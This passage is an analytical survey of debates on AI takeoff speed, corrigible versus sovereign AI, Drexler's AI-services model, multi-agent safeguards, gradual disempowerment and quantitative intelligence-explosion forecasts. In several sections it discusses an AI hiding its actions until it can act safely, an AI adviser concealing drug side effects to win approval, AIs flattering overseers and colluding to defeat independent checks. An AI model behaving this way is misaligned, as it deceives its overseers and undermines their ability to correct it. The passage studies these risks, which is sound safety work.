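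The argument about competitors would weaken the most. In the earlier table, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month. People that far behind may be unable to copy the leader's strategy at all. Strategy-stealing is the claim that people can keep the share of power they start with, not that everyone ends up with equal power. A leader this far ahead could take most of that share before they had anything comparable.

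A shorter takeoff weakens Christiano's grounds for optimism much more than it weakens his preference for corrigible AI. It gives him no reason to want a sovereign instead, because eight rounds of correction are better than none, and a developer with no time to check an AI's values would take an even greater risk by making it independent.

### What takeoff speed changes for researchers

Takeoff speed has a clearer effect on what safety researchers should do. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that it determines the answers to some basic questions about their job.

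If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. They should pick a technical problem and try to solve it. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will show up first in commercial systems that can't kill anyone, and companies will put large teams to work on them. Researchers today should look for the problems those teams will neglect. Shlegeris described this as a strange collaboration across time with future researchers, who will be more numerous but perhaps not cautious enough.

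This changed how Shlegeris saw Christiano's proposals. Developers who already use AI to answer questions will also use it to help evaluate the next AI, so he came to think of iterated distillation and amplification as a prediction of what people will do anyway, taken to its limit. He also admitted that he kept implicitly assuming a fast takeoff even after he was mostly persuaded of a slow one. His case suggests that people's plans can lag behind their forecasts, which makes it harder to tell what a forecast has caused.

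Shlegeris's distinction matters most if a good share of the dangerous problems have harmless early versions. An AI that waits to misbehave until it can do so safely would give companies nothing to fix beforehand at either takeoff speed.

How long AI stays near human level also matters. A critic of MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* objected that it wrongly wrote as though AI would vastly outdo people at a task very soon after first being able to do it. In most fields, the critic said, that takes years and sometimes decades. In reply, the critic was asked whether this undermined MIRI's basic point that there is a lot of room above human ability, or only affected whether people have to stop before AGI or can muddle through.

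The second possibility is the important one for Christiano. If AI will one day far surpass people, a few years at roughly human level would not remove the danger, but they would give overseers time to study systems that can do useful alignment research and can't yet overpower anyone. However, the critic's evidence comes from separate skills, and one system could be far below human level at some and far above it at others. There might then be no period when it is equal to people overall.

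### Whether repeated correction makes an AI more corrigible

The word "basin" suggests that an AI which starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more so, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In December 2025 the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen objected to this picture. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it, and design a fix. A corrigible AI doesn't interfere with this process, but the engineers still have to do the work themselves.

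In a related exchange, one side suggested that an AI will get better at corrigible reasoning as it gets smarter, and so will move deeper into the basin. The other answered that it moves deeper only because people fix problems. People also need a way to tell whether the AI is in the basin at all, particularly after a big change to its design.

In Christiano's argument, the AI plays some part in its own improvement, since it would want its successor to understand the overseer better. But the AI can only help with faults that it or the overseer can recognise. So correction could still succeed if Gillen's objection is right, but its success would have to come from the engineers understanding what they are doing.

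Max Harms, who wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, was not confident that small adjustments would always be enough to achieve it. If neural networks can become nearly corrigible but never perfectly so, developers could be seen as in the basin, where they can hope that each version will be better than the last. But they could also be seen as needing a different architecture, and an almost entirely new mind, to get any closer.

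Even perfect corrigibility may not be safe if the overseer's own judgement gets worse. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* notes that many powerful people seem to prefer advisers who reinforce their existing beliefs. They may also make innocent mistakes about unfamiliar things, such as which changes to their own minds are safe, or how to treat a message that an AI may have written to persuade them. The argument that a corrigible AI is safe therefore seems to depend on a second basin of attraction around the overseer's true values, so that she and the AI together move towards what she really cares about. More time would help if people used it to reflect, but they could also use it to listen to AIs that flatter them.

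### The 2021 debate with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded almost paragraph by paragraph to Christiano's essay on takeoff, and the two then had a conversation about it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces their conversation as a successor to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson thirteen years earlier.

Yudkowsky complained that the essay misdescribed his view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, annual growth would jump from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30% (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay around 5% until everybody suddenly died, so economists would never measure a year of 3,000% growth.

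Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions of a technology come first but denied that they have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, and that this made no difference to anyone. He also asked where the company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He repeated his argument against Robin Hanson that a small change to an ape's brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, and thought it didn't matter what evolution had been selecting for.

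He also doubted that early AI would show up in economic output. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly help. Regulators could also keep a good self-driving car off the road. This is a strong objection to measuring takeoff by world output, but it is much weaker against Christiano's argument for correction, because engineers could learn a lot about the AI's faults even if its vaccines spent years awaiting approval.

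The concealment he describes does threaten correction. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, and that might take only hours. Christiano's approach needs overseers and their AI helpers to spot such a system while it is waiting. A gradual takeoff gives them more time to look, but they could learn little from good behaviour alone.

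### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement that would be settled before the dangerous period. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance that economic growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. But he recognised that Yudkowsky would find it very hard to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

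Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would be settled sooner, about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students in which about 8% of entrants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6 under his rule, in at least one of those years.

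Christiano and Yudkowsky were competing for credit as forecasters. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold and Christiano gave 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if one did. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Yudkowsky had originally said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which allowed a few more months. In a comment preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the question to be about an AI built before the contest, because he had been predicting that and it was much more precise.

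In July 2025 two companies reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded its answers but did not check the model or the process behind them. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language and had access to a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

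OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental research model, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. Willison noted that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. A participant in the forecast discussion reported that the public prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had said beforehand that if AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. To him, gold would suggest that takeoff depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on the smooth scaling of machine learning. He would make a smaller update in the same direction if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which describes the 2025 result quite well.

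Gold is weaker evidence about takeoff than those numbers imply. An event that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another raises the first hypothesis from 30% to 46%, and Christiano planned to update slightly more than that toward a hard takeoff. But the 2:1 ratio comes from two people's guesses about a mathematics contest. One participant thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and not all of them shared Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. Christiano called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Little money had gone into automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete.

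The forecast helps test the simple explanation because Christiano committed to a large change in his expectations about takeoff before he knew the result. His list of changes covered dates, takeoff and how far to trust his own predictions, but not the kind of AI he wanted. If a 50% chance of hard takeoff would not have changed that, his preference for correctable assistants does not depend on thinking a slow takeoff nearly certain.

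### Where Christiano agreed, and what came later

In June 2022 Christiano answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agreed that catastrophically risky systems could exist soon, and that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until they pose a meaningful risk every year. He thought the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if there were a consensus.

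These are large concessions from someone who expects a gradual takeoff. A gradual takeoff gives people chances to correct their systems, but Christiano thinks people may not take them. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what researchers can do with those chances. He thought Yudkowsky's talk of a first critical try understated how much people can learn by trial and error on earlier, non-critical tries. He doubted that a pivotal act was the only way to stop others from building unaligned AI. And he argued that even if alignment is hard, or a particular method does not obviously work, it does not follow that nobody can solve the problem in time.

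That December he debated similar questions with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. In their joint summary, Alfour is pessimistic because developers are in a race to the bottom, the problem is hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and there is too little time. Only the last reason is directly about speed, and a gradual takeoff with many competitors could make the race worse.

In 2023 Christiano argued that the spread of commercial AI was already evidence for a slow takeoff. He guessed that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might think the sudden jump could come when AI revenue is anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, and is equally likely in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Revenue had passed two of those steps without a jump, which ruled out a third of the possibilities and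 should shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Reaching $100 billion without a jump would rule out two thirds of them.

A researcher who expected a fast takeoff did not accept this as his prediction. He thought that real AGI would need abilities that language models lacked, such as inventing new concepts and building on them indefinitely, so he couldn't infer how much language models would earn from how fast he expected AGI to take off. He compared it to trying to derive the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy. Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker systems won't transform the world first, and so must begin to doubt that prediction once those systems' revenue reaches some level.

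## Drexler and others: many AI services under existing institutions

Christiano's assistant is still one system that knows a great deal about its owner and acts for her in many areas of life. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone would need such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI systems could together surpass people at every task without any single system doing so. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

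### General ability without a general agent

Drexler used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. His standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about law, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the text. If developers train it harder for quality and efficiency, it uses more of its resources for translation and has less left for anything else.

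AI research also consists of tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these too, which will speed up further AI progress. Yudkowsky had imagined this feedback loop inside a single seed AI, but Drexler expected it to run across many tools and teams. He described general intelligence as the whole AI industry's ability to produce new services on demand. The industry could build a self-improving agent, but it doesn't need one to make progress.

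Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. A doctor learns on the job, so her abilities change as she works. A company can instead train an AI, freeze it, test the frozen version and sell a million copies that never change. It can then use reports from all the copies to train the next version. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a counter that would stop an AI after too many unreviewed self-improvements, but here it would stay at zero because the frozen copies don't improve themselves.

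### Designing a drug

MIRI's Nate Soares warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replied that biomedical research isn't a single task, and that it wouldn't make sense to give all of it to one system.

Suppose the health ministry from the earlier examples wants an antiviral drug. One service proposes molecules that should block the virus. It has no laboratory or patients, and its work ends when it hands over its list. A second service, from another company, predicts side effects, and its developer earns a bonus for every danger it finds. Others plan the trial, analyse the results, and check everyone's reports against the records. A review board decides whether the trial can start, and a regulator whether hospitals can use the drug.

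The checks depend on the services making independent errors. If one side-effect service misses a tenth of the dangerous molecules, two independent ones will together miss about a hundredth. If both companies built their service on the same model, the two may miss the same molecules, and the second would then add almost nothing. Drexler thought that developers could keep systems diverse, and that collusion among the systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

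The services could also try to manipulate the people who approve their work. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives, and a board has a 40% chance of approving it if told about the side effects and a 90% chance if not. An AI adviser trained to maximise expected lives saved would score 400 for disclosing the side effects and 900 for hiding them. Drexler proposed scoring advice by what would happen *if* people followed it. Both options would then score 1,000, so the adviser would gain nothing by hiding the side effects. He admitted that competition could bring the problem back, because companies whose advisers tell people what they like to hear may sell more advice.

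This arrangement hardly raises the question of a sovereign, because nobody needs to give the side-effect service a theory of what is good for humanity. If the service is faulty, hospitals can switch to a competitor, the regulator can withdraw its licence, and injured patients can sue. Engineers must still be able to retrain it, but much of the correction happens outside the AI. The off-switch problem is also milder, because it arises when a system has goals for what happens after it is switched off. A service that developers score only on its list of molecules has no obvious reason to develop such goals, provided that training produces a system as limited as its task.

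### Drexler's reasons, and what he expected about speed

Drexler saw three difficulties with the alternative, a value-aligned AI that takes control of the world. It seemed impossible to him to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust to run the world. It would also be hard to take control without provoking powerful opponents to strike first, which is close to Critch's later objection to pivotal acts. The first two difficulties would apply however long takeoff lasted, and only the third depends on who has power during it.

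Drexler wanted strong defences rather than a benevolent ruler. Before anyone built a dangerous agent, AI services could play attacker and defender in simulations, and governments could install the defences that held up. He pointed out that an AI has one of Bostrom's "superpowers" only if the rest of the world lacks anything comparable. A hostile superintelligence might therefore be extremely capable and still be unable to take over a well-prepared world.

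Drexler's view does not assume a slow takeoff. He expected that automated research could speed up AI progress enormously, and he saw no obvious limit to the pace. He thought ordinary dangers such as crime and economic disruption might therefore arrive sooner than people expected. He also accepted that if steep acceleration came from tools that one organisation kept to itself, that organisation could get far ahead of everyone else. Work can be divided among many AI services while one company owns all the best ones, and that company could have a decisive strategic advantage without having built a sovereign.

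Drexler therefore fits the simple explanation only loosely. He expected many systems and wanted them to stay under human direction, but his argument rests much more on how engineers build things and what customers want than on a forecast of takeoff speed. It is also unclear how much of the argument is a forecast, since his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

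The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents with open-ended goals would offer little extra value. One reader objected that many people would pay for an AI they could tell to make money by any means, with little supervision, and that bounded services don't offer this. Drexler himself had called money-maximising agents a particularly difficult problem. He thought that someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, that no clear line separates such agents from safe services, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

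Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well. His list of essays, *AI Prospects*, includes a January 2025 essay on how to make AI safe without trusting it and a June 2025 essay which says that even being a generalist will be a specialised role in the coming AI ecosystem. In the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and still prefers AI that people steer through structured workflows. He also hopes that abundance will give rival countries less to fight over and that better monitoring will let them verify agreements.

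### AI that takes decades to spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case on speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world and were still "normal" in their sense. They distinguish invention (new methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the adoption of those products), and argue that the three happen on different timescales. A laboratory might announce a model that designs drugs, but a company has to turn it into something chemists can use, and hospitals and regulators then have to change how they work. Narayanan stresses in his slides that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether the products will be useful.

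Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impacts to unfold over decades and existing institutions to be sufficient to keep humans in control, according to a course page at Aalborg University. They also deny that crossing any capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts, and they consider "superintelligent" AI, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. So they don't have to choose between a sovereign and a corrigible superintelligence. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to accidents and misuse.

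Their confidence in existing institutions would be hard to keep if the change took two years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's expectation that a vast population of superhuman AI agents could have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after it starts inventing. She also expects a great many AIs, but no regulator has ever licensed anything at that pace. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's own writer, want it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity has no bearing on how fast hospitals will adopt new technology.

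### General ability from many limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what happens if general intelligence first appears in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce by itself. The first has the second find company filings, the third extract the figures and the fourth analyse them, then writes up the result.

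They expect this partly because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists. Another reason was that individual agents in 2025 had patchy skills, and most models couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The argument from cost remains, but this second reason is weaker now. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the figure for one model at 16 hours or more.

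Tomašev and colleagues don't commit to a speed. Skills might accumulate slowly across the network, or a much better coordinating program might make thousands of existing agents generally intelligent almost at once. If connecting agents became nearly free, the network could also grow faster than anyone could build safeguards. There might be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives, so they suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve, and for stable clusters at the centre of the network. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, lists this kind of detection among the things its framework still lacks.

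Their safeguards come mostly from markets and finance. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm through malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading between agents when activity spiked, and agents that wrote junk into shared databases would pay a tax on it. The researchers think that regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning one opaque mind.

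They still require every agent to be corrigible as well as aligned. Authorised overseers must be able to interrupt an agent, along with any work it has delegated. If the ministry stops the service that plans drug trials, it must also find and stop the forty other services to which that one has delegated work. They acknowledge that safety checks take time and money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones, and that people may be unable to review transactions as fast as agents make them. They also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are easier to coordinate, but this is a drawback for Drexler's proposal, which relies on independent checks.

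By August 2026, organisations were rapidly deploying AI agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The paper treats failures in how agents interact separately from failures in the practices meant to govern them.

### How obedient systems could still leave people without control

The most serious objection to relying on many AI systems comes from people who also expect there to be many. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In some of them, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it. Each company keeps producing because, if it slowed down out of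 concern for people, the others would take its business.

Critch called such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it carries on much the same whoever performs each part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that it makes more sense to look at the market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, than at what particular firms do. On this view, making one company's AI perfectly corrigible changes little, because other companies would keep the process going.

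In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors generalised the argument. They argue that current trends and incentives could gradually erode people's influence over the economy and the state, even without hostile AI or any single transformative advance in capability.

Institutions have treated people reasonably well partly because they needed them. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies all fail if enough people walk out, and that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. Voting and law also matter, but voters who can't strike are easier to ignore.

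The health ministry shows how that dependence could disappear. First it replaces its clerks with AI services, because they are cheaper and make fewer mistakes. Hospitals do the same with much of their staff. As wages shrink, more of the government's tax revenue comes from AI companies, so the budget depends less on keeping the population fit for work and more on keeping those companies happy. Policy papers arrive faster than anyone can read them. The minister could reject a recommendation, but the last few hundred were good, and a neighbouring country that approves everything has lower costs. Over time the ministry comes to serve the companies that fund it, and patients wait longer because it no longer needs them.

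No AI has disobeyed anyone in this story. If the minister orders every system to shut down, every system will, and the hospitals will close that afternoon. The off switch works perfectly and nobody can afford to press it. (A leader might also use obedient machines to seize power on purpose, but the mechanism here needs no such plan.)

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, neither of which better alignment techniques would do.

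### Replies to the objection

One reader asked Critch why an aligned firm would end up using its resources against its own shareholders, since it could also automate everything, trade with other firms and produce about as efficiently as they do. This resembles Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The argument is a good one for shareholders, but it offers less to people who own no shares and have only their labour to sell. Shareholders can also get a result none of them wants, as when each factory serves its investors well but the factories together poison the river the investors drink from.

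Another reader asked for a single process of this kind worked out in full, with its cause and the evidence that it exists. That seems fair, since Critch's obvious examples, wars and economies, are so broad that almost anything could count as confirmation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. The health ministry story has the same weakness. People who are losing their jobs can still vote for some years, and they might vote to stop the automation, or riot. Whether they would act in time depends on speed, because a slow loss of power gives them longer to respond but may never produce an event shocking enough to make them want to.

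In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent for human institutions. Courts and ministries have survived many new technologies, and the people in them are good at protecting their roles. But an institution can survive and come to serve different interests, which is the outcome Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

Drexler gave a partial answer in 2019. He expected people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed wins, and to keep strategic ones, where they have time to think. An AI that can make an excellent decision can just as well list excellent options and let somebody choose. This argument is convincing for nuclear strategy. But most of a health ministry's decisions don't look strategic, and thousands of these small decisions can add up to a policy that nobody chose.

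### Whether many systems make corrigibility enough

Expecting many AI systems gives some reason to make them corrigible. People who notice that their institutions are drifting will want to change what the systems do, and they can't if the systems resist. A world of independent services can also survive a few that refuse correction, so each one matters less than a single superintelligence would. But Critch's two conditions for trouble, competition and the absence of anyone in charge, are also what make a world multipolar. So the more someone expects a multipolar world, the less they can rely on each AI's obedience to its operator to prevent that trouble.

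The risk of gradual disempowerment is not by itself a reason to want a sovereign AI, although anyone who thinks, like Bostrom, that rivals may need a singleton to end a race could argue for one. Kulveit and his co-authors look to human authorities instead. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they call for comprehensive regulation, international coordination, limits on how quickly AI gains influence, and new ways to strengthen human influence. All of these require AI that accepts human control and people with enough power left to exercise it.

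## How forecasts of speed and lead have moved since 2020

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argued about takeoff mostly by analogy to apes, reactors, farms and factories. Since about 2020, other researchers have tried to quantify it. A change in the kind of AI someone wants can only be a response to forecasts if the forecasts changed first, so the estimates and their dates both matter. There is much more evidence about speed than about lead.

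### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) examines whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or follow years of AI that is nearly as capable. It is based on a report he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In his model, AI improves continuously as developers use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. The model also includes growing spending on chips, research into better chips, and the help AI gives researchers before it can do all the research itself.

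This model produced the forecast, mentioned earlier, that AI would go from doing a fifth of jobs by value to doing all of them in about three years. Astral Codex Ten reported that he thought "slow takeoff" was the wrong name for this. His forecast gave people who expected gradual progress a reason to think it might last only a few years.

### What r measures

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that chip factories take a long time to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore asked what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and AI did all the research on AI software.

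They start with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, but physical limits would slow progress before then.

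The dividing line is whether each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

If software doubles r times per doubling of research, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling doubled the number of AI researchers, so they do that research in half the time it would otherwise take. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it accelerates.

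On the same scale, Bostrom's example of constant recalcitrance has an r of 1. In his most explosive example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and r would be infinite because no doubling would take more research than the one before.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more cautious formula. Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel does not double their output, and research needs chips for experiments as well as people or AIs to think. The paper represents both effects with a number p, with a median of 0.3, and multiplies the exponent by it, which gives 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but the change from one doubling to the next is much smaller.

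| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, simple formula | With p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Software progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson imagine software doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With r at 0.7 and the simple formula, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems from all sources, including new chips.

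### Estimates of r, and how much they can bear

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the number of researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic puzzle.

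Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and adjust it five times. They double it because more efficient training can also produce a more capable AI, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They then reduce it to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would no longer be growing. They reduce it again, to 1.7, because researchers in recent years could find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a fixed stock of chips would allow no new scales. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because improvements should be harder to find by 2030. That leaves a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

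This is a long chain of reasoning to base a forecast on. For the first adjustment, they chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and kept everything else the same, the median would be almost exactly 1, the line between acceleration and fading. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

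They also estimate how much faster research becomes when AI takes over. They imagine AI that can replace each researcher with thirty equally able AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast. They guess, using surveys, a simple economic model and other forecasters' work, that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They think software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, and they lower r steadily as software approaches those limits.

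Across many runs of its model with different values, the paper finds about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. It suggests that progress averaging thirty times the recent rate over a year would require a major change in how AI works.

In the middle of this forecast's range, the initial jump matters more than the acceleration that follows. The forecast assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress. An eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to about eleven days. At that constant rate, software would double 32 times in a year, which the forecast would count as four years of ordinary AI progress. With every value in the model at its median, software doubles about 26 times in the year. The doubling time at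 first shortens by at most a seventh, then lengthens as r drops below 1. So at the medians, the "explosion" is mostly a sudden increase in the number of researchers. The runaway feedback that Yudkowsky described appears in the more extreme runs.

Davidson and Houlden describe their view as intermediate. They forecast a slower takeoff than the days or weeks Bostrom found plausible. They also compare their forecast with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors. In its median forecast, AI goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligent AI researcher in eight months, and to superintelligence in every intellectual field five months later. Davidson and Houlden's model gives, very roughly, a 20% chance of faster progress than this. They also cite two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement.

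Davidson and Houlden's forecast leaves out any pause for people to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess legal risk. If a developer insisted on correcting each system before building the next, progress would be slower than they forecast. The forecast therefore can't show that there will be no time for correction, because it leaves out that time by assumption.

### Whether chips would hold the research back

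The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A company that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers would still have the same number of chips. Eth and Davidson accept that this would slow progress, but note that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them over time.

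Davidson and Houlden's model includes some of this drag. Thirty times as many researchers, each working thirty times as fast, do 900 times as much thinking, but in their simple economic model this speeds up progress only about 15 times. They assume more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers choose them better. If every idea needed its own large experiment, 900 times the thinking might add very little. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40%, which suggests they could make do with a lot less.

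Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The estimate doesn't show how far clever researchers could do without those experiments. They cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and chips and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice as much of either.

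Many algorithmic improvements may pay off only on bigger machines. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they catch up with the computing power available for training. In that case, an AI with a fixed stock of chips could keep making discoveries it couldn't use. Past estimates of algorithmic progress would also be misleading, because the stock of chips was growing all along. Davidson and Houlden's reduction from 3 to 1.7 was meant to allow for something like this, but it rests on comparing two image-recognition studies.

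Training time could also limit how quickly AI progress accelerates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that growth can't head toward infinity unless the time each feedback cycle takes rapidly approaches zero. When Davidson and Houlden modified their model so that each new AI has to be trained from scratch, their results hardly changed. But that version assumes developers use some of their software gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. If training has a minimum length, that version overestimates the speed of progress.

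### Whether the feedback has started

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, asked in September 2026 whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They distinguish this from full automation, because progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

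Their test checks whether a small gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up research enough to produce another gain of the same size. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On past data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each extra point makes researchers 15% more productive, 0.065 points makes them about 1% more productive. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research effort should eventually raise efficiency by another 1%, matching the original gain. If each point raises productivity by more than 15%, the feedback loop accelerates.

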